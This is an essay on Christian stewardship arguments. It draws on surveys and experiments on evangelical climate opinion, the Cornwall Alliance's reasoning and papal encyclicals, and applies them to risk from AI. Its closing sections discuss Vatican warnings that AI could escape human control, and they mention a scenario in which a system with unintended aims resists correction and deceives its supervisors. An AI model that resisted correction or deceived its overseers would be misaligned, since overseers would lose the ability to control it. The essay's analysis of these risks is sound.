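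Younger evangelicals worry more about the climate than older ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Younger evangelicals in the U.S. are more concerned than their elders* (2022). But Americans under 40 are less likely than older Americans to say that God gave humans a duty to care for the earth. If creation-care teaching explained young people's concern, one would expect them to be more likely to believe in this duty.

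Konisky's result is a poor test of the message, because most churchgoers hardly heard it. Alper found that among Americans who attend services at least once or twice a month, 8% heard a great deal or quite a bit about climate change in sermons, while seven in ten heard little or nothing. National Catholic Reporter describes a survey of Christian leaders in which the great majority accepted that humans are changing the climate, but nearly half had never mentioned it to their congregations. The assistant pastor at Northland who kept quiet for fear of losing members was evidently typical.

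Those who did hear about climate change in church were more likely to be concerned about it (68%, compared with 38% of the rest). As Alper notes, this does not prove that sermons persuade people. People may choose a church whose views they share, or remember the sermons that interested them.

There is less evidence on behavior. In a 2021 Pew survey, which Alper also reports, 13% of evangelicals had given money, volunteered, protested or contacted an official about climate change in the past year, compared with 28% of Black Protestants and 31% of people with no religion. Religious groups hardly differed in everyday habits such as wasting less food, except that evangelicals were the least likely to cut down on meat.

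Among British Christians, regular churchgoing goes with more concern for the environment. Theos (2025), a Christian think tank, found in British Election Study data that people who call themselves Christian were the least environmentally friendly group. But those who practised their religion were greener than those who did not, and frequent churchgoers did more for the environment. The American pattern is probably due to something about American politics or churches rather than to Christian devotion itself.

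### Experiments with scripture and religious leaders

The surveys do not show whether a stewardship message would work on people who received it. Shin and Preston (2021), in *Green as the Gospel*, tested this in one of their three studies, which had 1,389 participants combined. Religious participants read Bible passages that support stewardship, passages that support dominion, or a passage on neither theme. Those who read about stewardship expressed more concern about climate change than either other group. Because their concern also exceeded that of the neutral group, the results indicate that the stewardship passages raised concern, and that the difference did not come only from the dominion passages lowering it.

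This is the best evidence that the biblical case for stewardship can itself change attitudes. But the test was undemanding, because participants read verses a researcher had picked, nobody argued for the other reading of Genesis, and expressing concern in a questionnaire is easy. Outside the laboratory, evangelicals hear about Genesis from pastors and broadcasters, some of whom prefer that other reading.

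In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found in two national surveys, with 2,544 respondents, that "protecting God's creation" was among the main reasons Christians gave for wanting to reduce global warming. Because people may not have been persuaded by the reasons they give, Goldberg and colleagues also ran an experiment and then a preregistered replication, with 1,620 participants in total. They reported that messages presenting environmental protection as a Christian moral concern raised Christians' engagement with the issue.

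An appeal that names religious leaders may backfire with some audiences. In September 2022 Pew told about a third of a separate sample of more than 3,000 adults that many religious leaders, including Pope Francis and leaders of the National Association of Evangelicals, saw a religious obligation to do less harm to the environment. Another third read a similar sentence about scientists, and the rest read neither. Alper reports that the sentence about religious leaders made almost no difference overall. Among Catholics, 64% of those who read neither sentence said humans were doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm, compared with 76% of those who read about religious leaders and 74% of those who read about scientists. Among white evangelicals, the share was 51% for those who read neither sentence and 41% for those who read about religious leaders. That difference is not statistically significant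 by the usual standard, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, one possible explanation is that the mention of Pope Francis annoyed some of them.

Pew also asked these participants how much people should sacrifice now to keep the environment healthy for future generations. Naming religious leaders did not significantly change the answers in any group. This result is more discouraging for the stewardship argument than the first, because the argument is about duties to later generations.

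In *Evangelizing the environment* (2010), Djupe and Gwiasda proposed that how a leader reached a decision could persuade people, apart from who the leader was. The signers of the 2006 climate statement had revealed something of how they reached theirs by admitting their earlier hesitation, but most evangelicals would have seen the statement as a list of names in a newspaper advertisement.

### A climate scientist at evangelical colleges

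Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and an evangelical, is a well-known example of the trusted insider that creation-care groups have looked for. In *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (2017), Webb and Hayhoe studied how one of her lectures affected students at Houghton College in New York State. According to Hillman (2017), 88 undergraduates filled in surveys before and after it. About half were conservatives and Republicans, and 63% identified as evangelicals (thinc.blog, *Katharine Hayhoe Successful in Raising Evangelical Climate Awareness*, 2017). Some students heard her in person, and others watched a recording, with or without a part on common misconceptions. All three groups moved towards accepting climate science by about the same amount.

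The study was small. Every group heard a lecture, so some students may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers hoped for. The researchers were also not detached, since Brian Webb was the college's sustainability coordinator and Doug Hayhoe is the lecturer's father.

Hayhoe, Webb and Mark Bloom answered some of these doubts with a larger study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (2019). They showed a recorded lecture to students at three evangelical institutions, in New York State, Texas and Canada. Afterwards, students accepted more of the science on almost every question, and the most conservative group gained as much as the others. Most of the gains were still significant after a month, which a wish to please their teachers would not easily explain.

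The researchers also showed some students a version without the biblical material, and the gains were just as large except on one question about Christian responsibility. Bloom and Webb, with Doug Hayhoe, suggested that the evangelical college setting, including the faculty member who sponsored the lecture, might matter more than the religious content. If they are right, the students responded to their own community's permission to take the science seriously, and the theology of stewardship added little. However, the experiment cannot rule out that students at a Christian college already know this theology well enough to supply it themselves.

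The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side* fairly objected that the students had heard only one side of the argument. The share who were concerned about global warming rose from under half to over 70%, but at that point nobody had shown them a sceptic's lecture, whereas most evangelicals do hear sceptics.

### Who controls the earth's future

The belief most relevant to human extinction is that God would not permit it. In *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, Kane and Perry first tested a version of this belief using a PRRI survey of more than 5,300 Americans. The more strongly people agreed that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth", the less they worried about climate change and the less they supported policies against it, even after Kane and Perry adjusted for politics and other religious differences.

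They then randomly assigned more than 3,300 adults to read one of two invented articles or no article. In one article, religious scholars agreed that God, not humanity, controls the earth's future, and in the other they agreed on the reverse. Readers of the article about God's control were less likely than readers of the other to consider climate change a major problem or think it required new policies. They were also less likely to take the small step of requesting information from the government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

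The title of Kane and Perry's account emphasizes the harm done by belief in God's control, but they say that the article about human control had the stronger effect. The result is therefore at least as much about what encourages concern as about what discourages it. Their articles also presented control as belonging either to God or to humans, a choice that theologians such as Placher have rejected. No article said that God is sovereign and humans must still answer for what they do. A preacher of stewardship would deliver that message, and the results do not show how it would have affected readers.

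### Opinion before and after *Laudato Si’*

On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis issued *Laudato Si’*, an encyclical that presented action on climate change as a moral duty. It was the largest test of a religious appeal on the subject. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used telephone interviews with 1,381 Americans in the week before the encyclical and another 1,374 two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both samples.

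Li and colleagues found that Americans who knew of the pope's encyclical were more polarised about climate change than those who did not. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Many conservative Catholics responded to the conflict between the pope and their political allies by trusting the pope less on this subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* says that these Catholics' worldviews and political identities "override their deference to religious authority".

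The study's design does not support so strong a conclusion, because people were not assigned to hear of the encyclical. Those who had heard of it probably followed the news more closely, and such people tend to be more partisan already. Two weeks is also a short time for a long document to have any effect, especially if parish priests were still reading it. A second study from the same centre used the survey data to examine how the message worked. It found that people accepted or rejected the message according to how credible they thought Francis was, and that liberal views raised his credibility while conservative views lowered it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017).

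Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had panel data, in which the same people answer before and after an event, so they could track changes of mind instead of comparing different groups of people. They found evidence that Francis both changed what Catholics believed about the science and led them to see climate change as a moral question. Because panel data are better suited to detecting persuasion, this result should carry more weight on whether any Catholics changed their minds. The result is compatible with the finding that conservatives resisted.

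Shin and Preston's third study fits both results. On average, reading part of the encyclical strengthened participants' belief in climate change and their sense that it was a moral issue, but the effect depended on how much they liked the pope.

### What to expect of a similar appeal about AI

Pollsters have begun to ask religious Americans about AI, but mostly about its effects on religion. In September 2025 Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptists' publishing house, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity* reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on their faith. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures of 67% for churchgoers with evangelical beliefs and 55% for the others. A year later, 83% of practising Christians and 94%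 of pastors told the Christian polling firm Barna that they worried about AI misinterpreting the Bible, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* (2026). Neither result shows whether respondents had thought about a loss of control over AI.

Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports an online survey of 1,514 adults in November 2025, in which 57% of practising Christians called AI a threat, the same as the national figure. Among practising Christians, 62% thought AI was making the world better, compared with 53% of all adults. Barna surveyed 442 Protestant pastors a month later, and 72% called AI a threat. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. The published figures do not separate fear of extinction from fear for jobs or for the truth.

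Devout Americans were much less worried than others about climate, but they are about as worried as everyone else about AI, and their pastors are more worried still, which gives a religious appeal a better starting point. The parties have also not divided over AI as they did over climate. Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) cites three surveys of voters in 2025 that found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption, the proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, but other pollsters have found similar views. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of October 2026 in which 64% of Americans thought so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development down but not stop it.

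If party was the main obstacle on climate, an appeal to stewardship should do better on AI for as long as this lasts. It might not last. Pope Leo XIV has made AI a theme of his papacy. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that 78% of American Catholics view him favourably, down from 84% in the summer of 2025, and that many of them think President Trump has been too critical of him. Conservative Catholics trusted Francis less on climate when he disagreed with their political allies, and they could do the same with Leo on AI if Republican leaders came to oppose limits on it.

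Belief in God's protection could be a bigger obstacle to concern about extinction than it was to concern about climate. A Christian who is sure that God will not let humans destroy the earth can still worry about floods and failed harvests, but has little reason to worry about extinction. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a study in which people who expected humans to cause the end of the world took global risks more seriously, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme preventive measures. These findings are correlational, but they agree with Kane and Perry's experimental results.

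Even believers who accept the danger may not act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026 in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A preacher who convinced a congregation that AI might destroy humanity would only have brought its members to a view that about a quarter of American voters already hold, and most of those voters don't rank AI among their top two issues.

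## The Cornwall Alliance and the case against climate alarm

The best-organised religious opponents of climate policy also claim to speak for stewardship. The Cornwall Alliance for the Stewardship of Creation, which describes itself as evangelical, argues that people who want to limit carbon emissions are the bad stewards. Its founding text, *The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship* (2000), is named after West Cornwall, Connecticut, where the drafters had met. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Catholics, Protestants and Jews, according to ReligionLink's *The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship*. The organisation followed in about 2005. Its national spokesman in 2009 was Calvin Beisner, who had attacked the 1994 creation-care declaration.

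### Humans as producers

The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship (2000) complains that many people see humans as "principally consumers and polluters rather than producers and stewards". It holds that humans, as bearers of God's image, can add to the earth's abundance, and it denies that untouched land is the ideal. It argues that nobody would have reason to be a steward if human management could never improve the earth.

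Beisner had already made a biblical case for this in *Where Garden Meets Wilderness* (1997). He distinguished the garden, which Adam must keep (Genesis 2:15), from the rest of the earth, which humans must subdue (Genesis 1:28). In his view, the human task is to turn wilderness into garden. DeWeese relies on a pronoun to extend the duty of keeping to the whole earth. Beisner's reading fits the story at least as well, since God later banishes Adam to the land outside Eden, and it also explains the purpose of subduing the earth.

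Vijay Jayaraj, an India-based research associate of the Alliance, makes the same case more bluntly in The Christian Post's *What the modern environmental narrative gets wrong*. He writes that God made the world as a workshop, not a museum piece, and that the fall made human work harder without cancelling the dominion mandate. He compares a steward who won't harvest for fear of disturbing the field to the lazy servant in the parable of the talents. His best evidence is that growing $1,000 worth of crops took 1.9 hectares in 1961 and only 0.6 hectares by 2020.

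Some evangelical critics said the Alliance had forgotten about sin, and one post on the evangelical blog Vanguard Church (2009) accuses it of denying the power of the fall. That is unfair to the signers of 2000, who wrote that people have "defiled the good creation" and that control over nature enables them to do great harm. They also listed hazardous waste in countries without adequate regulation among the real problems. But they drew few practical conclusions from human sinfulness, and generally preferred private property and economic freedom to government management. Michael Roberts (2009), an Anglican clergyman and geologist, thought instead that the Alliance made too much of the fall. On an email list of the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christian scientists, he called its 2009 declaration "nonsense" and traced it partly to Beisner's belief that the fall had cursed the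 earth, leaving a wilderness for humans to improve.

The parable of the talents supports Jayaraj's point that doing nothing can be a failure of stewardship. It is less helpful on how much risk to take, because both servants who trade with their master's money double it, and nobody in the story loses any.

### A climate designed to correct itself

On 3 December 2009, days before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, the Cornwall Alliance (2009) released *An Evangelical Declaration on Global Warming*. Its signers believed that God's design and continuing care had made the earth "robust, resilient, self-regulating, and self-correcting". They denied that "minuscule changes in atmospheric chemistry" could dangerously alter the climate, and attributed recent warming to natural cycles. The underlying thought is that a wise designer would not let a slight disturbance ruin a creation on which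 all life depends.

Jayaraj (2025), in *Reclaiming Our Biblical Calling in the Age of Sensationalism*, supports this with Genesis 8:22, where God promises after the flood that seedtime and harvest, cold and heat, will not cease while the earth remains. He concludes that the climate is "God's domain". The promise is too limited to support that conclusion, because God says that the seasons will continue, not that every harvest will succeed, and later in Genesis a famine lasts seven years.

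In 2014 the Alliance stated its view more carefully. It granted that ignorant or malicious people can do some damage, but held that natural systems are more likely to suppress the damage than to magnify it into a catastrophe. In *Global warming*, a reply on the climate website Skeptical Science, the blogger dana1981 (2014) took the Alliance to believe that the climate can correct any damage humans do, which overstates its claim about what is likely. Most climate scientists, however, think the processes that amplify warming outweigh those that dampen it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Carbon dioxide is a tiny part of the atmosphere, but humans have increased it by about half since the eighteenth century. The natural cycles to which the Alliance appeals also weaken its case, since a climate that has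 moved in and out of ice ages does not always return quickly to where it was.

Belief in a wise creator has not led evangelical scientists such as John Houghton to the Alliance's conclusion. GFM Archives' *Evangelicals Address Global Warming at Oxford Conference* records that Houghton, a former co-chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scientific work, signed the 2002 Oxford Declaration on Global Warming. Beisner's own opinion changed while his theology stayed the same. At the 2009 launch he told Kelly, a reporter for Baptist Press, that the group had earlier thought natural causes might account for a major part of recent climate change, but was now convinced that they were "the overwhelming cause". He attributed the change to new studies, which is unsurprising because the doctrine of creation is compatible with either view.

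The Alliance's Christian opponents don't need to show that God made a fragile earth, although MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, has praised the Alliance for challenging them to do so. A believer may see God's design in the way the human body heals cuts and fights off infections, but people still die of poison. Similarly, a well-made climate could recover from volcanic eruptions and still be badly damaged by two centuries of burning coal and oil.

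### Wealth and energy as protection for the poor

The Alliance's economic argument does not depend on its theology. MasterResource points out that atheists and agnostics could accept most of the 2014 statement with slight changes. In 2000, the signers called a clean environment "a costly good", which societies can afford as they grow richer. In 2009, the Alliance added that the poor spend a larger share of their income on energy, so carbon limits act like a regressive tax. It said such limits would also slow economic growth and thereby "condemn millions to premature death". The 2014 statement attributes about 4 million premature deaths a year, mostly among women and children, to smoke from dirty cooking and heating fuels.

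Jayaraj adds that average life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2023, while fossil fuel use grew enormously. He also says that extreme poverty fell from 38% of the world's population in 1990 to 8.5% in 2024. He complains that his city pursues a net-zero target but cannot clear its garbage or keep the power on, and he argues that lenders who refuse to fund fossil fuel projects are holding back Africa.

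This is the strongest part of the Alliance's case. People with solid houses, good roads and hospitals survive storms that kill their poorer neighbours, and a poor country that gave up much of its growth to prevent a tiny amount of warming could easily lose more lives than it saved. However, Jayaraj's figures do not show how much of the progress came from fossil fuels, since vaccines and sewers spread in the same period. We also cannot tell from the benefits of past energy use whether burning more coal now would do more good than harm.

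The Clothesline Report (2012) carried a reply in which a Christian Reformed Church task force cited a warning that poor societies will have "fewer options and resources than wealthier societies to adapt". DeWeese also observes that environmental damage usually falls on the poorest. These critics share the Alliance's premise that wealth protects people, but conclude that rich countries should stop creating dangers that the poor cannot afford to escape. Their conclusion and the Alliance's can both be right. How far to cut emissions then depends on how much harm the warming would do and how much the cuts would cost.

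Those costs have changed since 2009, when the Alliance denied that renewable energy could replace fossil and nuclear fuels "with present or near-term technology". Solar power is now about 90% cheaper, although supplying it reliably after dark still costs extra. In 2025 Jayaraj still called green technology "wholly inadequate for lifting nations out of poverty". The complaint about regressive taxes is also weaker than it looks, because a government can return carbon tax revenue to poor households.

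### Proven problems and speculative ones

The Cornwall Declaration proposes five ways to tell real environmental problems from "merely alleged" ones. It describes real problems as proven and well understood, often local, of special concern to people in developing countries, firmly established as dangers to life, and fixable by cost-effective means. It describes alleged problems as speculative, supposedly "global and cataclysmic in scope", of concern mainly to environmentalists in wealthy countries, very unlikely to hurt anyone, and too expensive to fix for a doubtful benefit. It puts poor sanitation in the first group and destructive man-made warming, overpopulation and rampant species loss in the second.

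Asking about evidence and cost is reasonable, but whether a danger is real does not depend on who worries about it. The test of scope counts a problem's large scale against it, even though that scale would make the problem most important to prevent. The demand for proof cannot be met for human extinction, because nobody could observe it and then prevent it.

Jayaraj supports the same distinction with a history of false alarms. He says that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age that never came, and that fears about the ozone layer were another false alarm. The ozone example works against him, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer, and it has begun to recover. If prevented disasters count as false alarms, every successful steward will look like an alarmist afterwards. Jayaraj also quotes Proverbs 14:15, in which the simple believe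 everything and the prudent watch their steps. The next verse describes the wise as cautious and the fool as reckless.

He is more convincing when he says that humans are responsible only for what they control. He writes that people do not steward the sun, the volcanoes or the clouds, only "the resources and the local systems that God has given us". This limit is sensible, but it does not exclude carbon emissions, most of which come from power stations, vehicles and factories that people build and run.

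In November 2026 Jayaraj criticised the World Council of Churches, whose 356 member churches represent more than half a billion Christians. The council had dismissed the $1.3 billion raised at a United Nations summit on desertification as "a drop in the ocean" and called for "ecological metanoia", or repentance. In The Patriot Post's *Church Needs Repentance for Climate Fear, Not for Human Progress* (2026), he asked which measurement proved the threat. According to the column's summary, a church that repeats frightening claims without checking the data bears false witness against its neighbour.

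The commandment against false witness applies equally to unchecked reassurance. In December 2025 Jayaraj wrote that findings from the US Environmental Protection Agency "make it clear" that carbon dioxide does not endanger public health. After the agency repealed its endangerment finding in February 2026, the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health's *Consortium Statement on the Repeal of the Endangerment Finding* quoted the president of the American College of Physicians as saying that "overwhelming scientific evidence" showed that greenhouse gas emissions were harming Americans' health.

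### Money and politics

Each side of the evangelical climate dispute has accused the other of serving its donors. Critics of the 2006 climate statement suspected a link to abortion because the Hewlett Foundation, which supported the statement, also funded family planning. Critics of the Cornwall Alliance objected to payments connected with that group, according to ReligionLink's *The evangelical divide on global warming*. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, reports in *Cornwall Alliance for the Stewardship of Creation* that tax forms list the Alliance at the same address as the James Partnership, a related non-profit, and CDR Communications, a media company. The shared address suggests shared management, but it isn't evidence of who paid for the Alliance's work.

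The Alliance's political connections are easier to establish. A U.S. Senate committee printed the Cornwall Declaration in the record of its June 2007 hearing on religious views of global warming. In 2008 the Alliance led the "We Get It!" campaign against the Evangelical Climate Initiative, Baptist Press reported. Jayaraj also works for the CO2 Coalition, a Virginia group that argues more carbon dioxide is beneficial. Vanguard Church said the Alliance's aspirations sounded more like the Republican platform than an evangelical consensus.

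Distrust of government is common throughout this side of the debate. In 2009 the Alliance warned that climate policies would require an "enormous and dangerous expansion of government control over private life". The Standing for Freedom Center's *How Should Christians Think About Climate Alarmism?*, published by Liberty University, an evangelical institution in Virginia, goes further and calls alarmism a Trojan horse for such control. These commitments help explain why the Alliance finds some evidence more persuasive than other evidence, but they do not refute its arguments about energy and poverty, just as Hewlett's money does not refute the climate statement.

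### How the arguments would apply to AI

None of these declarations mentions AI, and the Alliance's 2026 columns, as listed in The Patriot Post's *Cornwall Alliance*, are mainly about climate, diet and poverty. Any conclusion about AI drawn from its reasoning is therefore an inference, not the Alliance's own position.

The argument from a robust creation applies poorly to AI. In that argument, the climate is reliable because its designer is wise, but AI is designed by fallible people, who according to the Cornwall Declaration have "often ignored their Creator, harmed their neighbors". God's promise after the flood concerns the seasons and does not extend to software. A believer could still trust God to protect humanity from its own machines, but that trust would rest on providence and would apply equally if God had made a fragile earth.

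Jayaraj limits stewardship to the things God has left in human hands, and AI fits that description more clearly than climate does. People build the chips, choose the training data and decide when to release a model. If they lost control of AI, they could no longer exercise that stewardship, which is a reason to act beforehand.

Some Christians already use the argument that humans are producers to support building AI. But the Cornwall Declaration of 2000 called the human person "the most valuable resource on earth" because humanity alone can develop other resources. A superintelligence would be better at that than any human. To keep their high view of people, the declaration's signers would have to base it only on people being made in God's image.

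The argument from wealth applies more easily to AI. If AI brings cheaper medicine and faster growth, more people will die if it is delayed, many of them poor. But wealth protects people from floods because it pays for walls and warnings. It is much less clear how wealth could protect them from a system that had escaped human control, especially if that system also produced the wealth.

The benefits and burdens of AI also do not necessarily fall on the same people. In an interview with Frantz, *Susannah Crockford Traces How Protestant Themes Frame Discourse Around Climate Change*, the anthropologist Susannah Crockford argues that data centres sacrifice the land and water of communities that never consented. She considers this worse than fossil fuels, which at least power the economy. A May 2026 article in The Patriot Post, the conservative site that carries the Alliance's columns, makes a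 similar complaint in the name of stewardship, though Crockford would disagree with the Alliance about almost everything else. The article adds that AI "is consolidating power in ways few technologies have matched". Christians who oppose climate laws because they fear concentrated power could fear AI for the same reason, though a government strong enough to halt AI development would worry them too.

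The objection to speculative dangers applies almost word for word to extinction caused by AI. Such an extinction would be global and cataclysmic, it has never happened, and most of the people who write about it live in rich countries. It would therefore fail several of the Cornwall tests whatever researchers found when they examined the models. The cost test is more discriminating, because it favours safety testing and secure laboratories, which are cheap compared with replacing the world's energy supply, but counts heavily against a long halt to AI development.

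In a paper for a Bible conference, the climate sceptic Clough (2010) wrote that if human emissions were causing a global catastrophe, "unprecedented policy changes can be ethically justified". Someone who agrees with Clough can consistently oppose carbon limits and support strict limits on AI, if they find the evidence of catastrophic risk from AI convincing.

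## Papal teaching from Laudato Si' to Magnifica Humanitas

The last two popes have treated climate and AI as one problem, though someone who agrees with Clough can treat them as separate questions. In *Laudato Si'*, Francis (pope 2013–2025) traced the damage to nature to a mistaken way of using technology. His successor, Leo XIV, applied the same diagnosis to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). Both texts are encyclicals, letters to the whole church that carry more authority than almost anything else a pope writes. Catholic officials and theologians warned in two lower-ranking Vatican documents, from 2025 and March 2026, that AI might threaten human survival or escape human control. Leo did not discuss extinction by AI, and several writers who take that danger seriously have asked why.

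### Dominion in *Laudato Si’*

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis (2015) answered Lynn White's nearly fifty-year-old charge against Christianity without naming him. He conceded that Christians had sometimes misread the Bible, and said they must now "forcefully reject" the idea that being made in God's image and given dominion justifies absolute domination over other creatures. He read Genesis 1:28 together with Genesis 2:15, where Adam is to till and keep the garden, and took "keeping" to mean caring, protecting, overseeing and preserving. On this reading, a community may take what it needs to live on but must keep the earth fruitful for later generations. He cited the usual texts on God's ownership of the earth, Psalm 24:1 and Leviticus 25:23. He later complained that Christians had often passed on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world", and said that dominion properly means "responsible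 stewardship".

This is the familiar stewardship reading. Francis quotes "have dominion" but passes over "subdue", a weakness DeWeese found in most Christian writing on the environment. He therefore offers no answer to Beisner, who thinks humans should keep the garden and subdue the wilderness. But Francis does endorse prudent development, which he calls the best way of caring for the world because it brings out a potential that God put there. His example is medicine.

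Francis is more original in explaining how humans fail in this trust. In his reading of Genesis, sin began when humans presumed to take God's place and refused to admit their limits as creatures, and this distorted their mandate to rule. Riedener found a similar idea in Aquinas's account of pride. Francis's remedy is to speak again of a Father "who alone owns the world".

Francis also calls the world fragile, whereas the Cornwall Alliance calls it robust. He bases his view on what he sees happening, not on a doctrine about how God designs things, and concludes that people must find intelligent ways of "directing, developing and limiting our power".

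On human survival, Francis quotes his predecessor Benedict XVI, who wrote that the church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". The words "above all" put this duty ahead of the duty to care for nature. This is the closest a pope has come to the third step of the stewardship argument, that the trust covers humanity's survival, though neither pope argues for it at length. Francis also quotes the bishops of New Zealand, who asked what "Thou shall not kill" means when a fifth of the world's people consume so much that they rob poor nations and future generations of what they need to survive. Like Riedener, the bishops place harm to people not yet born under the ban on killing. But they were thinking of descendants who would be born and go hungry, whereas extinction would prevent descendants from being born at all.

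The encyclical does not promise that God will prevent human extinction, so it doesn't support Catholics who think he would never permit it. Francis insists that God is all-powerful, can intervene in the world and can bring good out of the evil people do. But he also says that God counts on human cooperation, and that people are free to use their intelligence in ways that lead to "decadence and mutual destruction".

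### The technocratic paradigm

Francis considered pollution and the loss of species to be symptoms of what he called the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit decide what technology is for. In his account, people treat the world as something formless, "completely open to manipulation", and use the methods of science to possess and transform it. This habit spreads beyond science, so that businesses accept every technical advance that promises a profit, politicians follow the businesses, and people come to assume that more power is progress. Francis took much of this from Romano Guardini, a German priest and philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, including the remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well".

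The history in this account is doubtful. Francis says that for a long time people worked with what nature allowed, as if receiving it from nature's hand, but farmers and shipbuilders had stripped many Mediterranean hillsides long before the scientific method existed.

Francis's description of power has lasted better, and it fits the AI industry of 2026 at least as well as it fitted the energy companies of 2015. He wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of human DNA had given those with the knowledge, and above all the money, "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". He thought it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have such power. He also argued that technical products are not neutral, because they shape how everyone lives in ways that suit powerful groups.

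Francis is less clear about whether anyone can escape technology's control. In one paragraph he says that using technology as a mere instrument is now "inconceivable", because its internal logic dominates the people who use it. Four paragraphs later he says people are free to limit and direct it, giving the example of small producers who choose cleaner methods. Taken strictly, the first statement contradicts the second. He probably meant that escape is rare and difficult, since he goes on to ask for it, writing that nobody wants to return to the Stone Age, "but we do need to slow down".

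The diagnosis helps to explain why companies would race to build something that their own leaders consider dangerous, but it is less useful for deciding what to stop. A firm may develop a vaccine for profit, by methods that treat nature as raw material, and still save millions of lives. A steward has to know how dangerous a thing is as well as why people want it. In a passage of *Laudato Si'* that is more helpful on this point, Francis says that people should halt or change a project that may do serious and irreversible damage, even without indisputable proof, and that this in effect reverses the burden of proof. He was writing about environmental damage, but extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm.

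In *Laudate Deum* (2023), a shorter sequel on climate, Francis extended the argument to AI, which he saw as a new advance of the technocratic paradigm because it starts from the idea of a human being without limits. In the same chapter he wrote that humans had become "highly dangerous beings", able to threaten many other creatures and their own survival. He did not say that AI might cause human extinction.

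### *Antiqua et Nova* on existential risk

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) made that connection fifteen months later. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture wrote this note on AI, and Francis approved it. It warns that autonomous weapons that can kill precisely are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, which some AI researchers fear could threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". The note says that this danger "demands serious attention".

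They use the term more loosely than Bostrom does, since humanity could recover from the loss of a region. They also describe only one route to disaster, while many researchers worry less about armed drones than about general-purpose systems, built for research or office work, that turn out to have aims nobody intended.

In the next paragraph the departments call the risks from AI itself "theoretical" and say that misuse by people with malicious intentions is the more pressing concern. They reason that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that history shows what people do with power. Past atrocities are good evidence about misuse but not about a loss of control, which would be unprecedented, so a ranking based on history will always put loss of control lower.

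To keep humanity from destroying itself, the departments also call for firm opposition to any use of technology that "inherently" endangers people's lives or dignity. This demand plainly covers a weapon that chooses its own targets, but the word "inherently" makes it much harder to apply to a general model that writes software and summarises contracts, and that may or may not have picked up a dangerous aim in training. When effects are uncertain, the departments say that appropriate responses should follow as those effects "become clearer". This is sensible for bias in hiring software, which people can correct after they find it, but it would be useless against extinction, and it is weaker than what Francis had said about irreversible damage.

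In its most useful passage for the stewardship argument, *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only a human being can be morally responsible, and quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". It also says that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. If both claims are right, handing the world over to AI is a breach of trust even if the AI manages it well, because a steward may hire help but may not hand control to something that can never answer to his master. This objection does not depend on any estimate of the risk, but it applies only to a deliberate handover, not to an accident.

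### The International Theological Commission on losing control

A second document, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), appeared on 4 March 2026. It is mostly about the wish to redesign human nature. Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy* explains that the commission is an advisory body whose guidance the pope may reject, but that what it publishes with his approval tends to indicate where papal teaching is heading. The commission's members approved the text unanimously, and Leo approved its publication.

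The commission distinguishes ordinary AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a future technology able to replace all the "computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". It mistakenly expects AGI to depend on quantum processors, when the companies pursuing AGI use conventional chips. The commission also calls the goal "still far off", although the heads of several leading companies were then predicting it within a few years, but it adds that its concerns hold whether AGI is distant or near.

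If people knowingly let parts of their own intelligence weaken, the commission says, AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". Some expect that people would then ask AI to manage the problems AI has created. Each round would leave humans less able to regain control, until the process became irreversible. The commission notes that some present this as almost natural, a kind of destiny, though humans would have started it.

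In the commission's scenario, people slowly lose control of AI systems because they stop supervising them. This is closer to the negligence of the stewards in the Gospels than the scenario that most worries safety researchers, in which a system with unintended aims resists correction. Keeping doctors, officers and engineers in practice would guard against the slow loss of control, but it would do little about a system that deceived well-trained supervisors.

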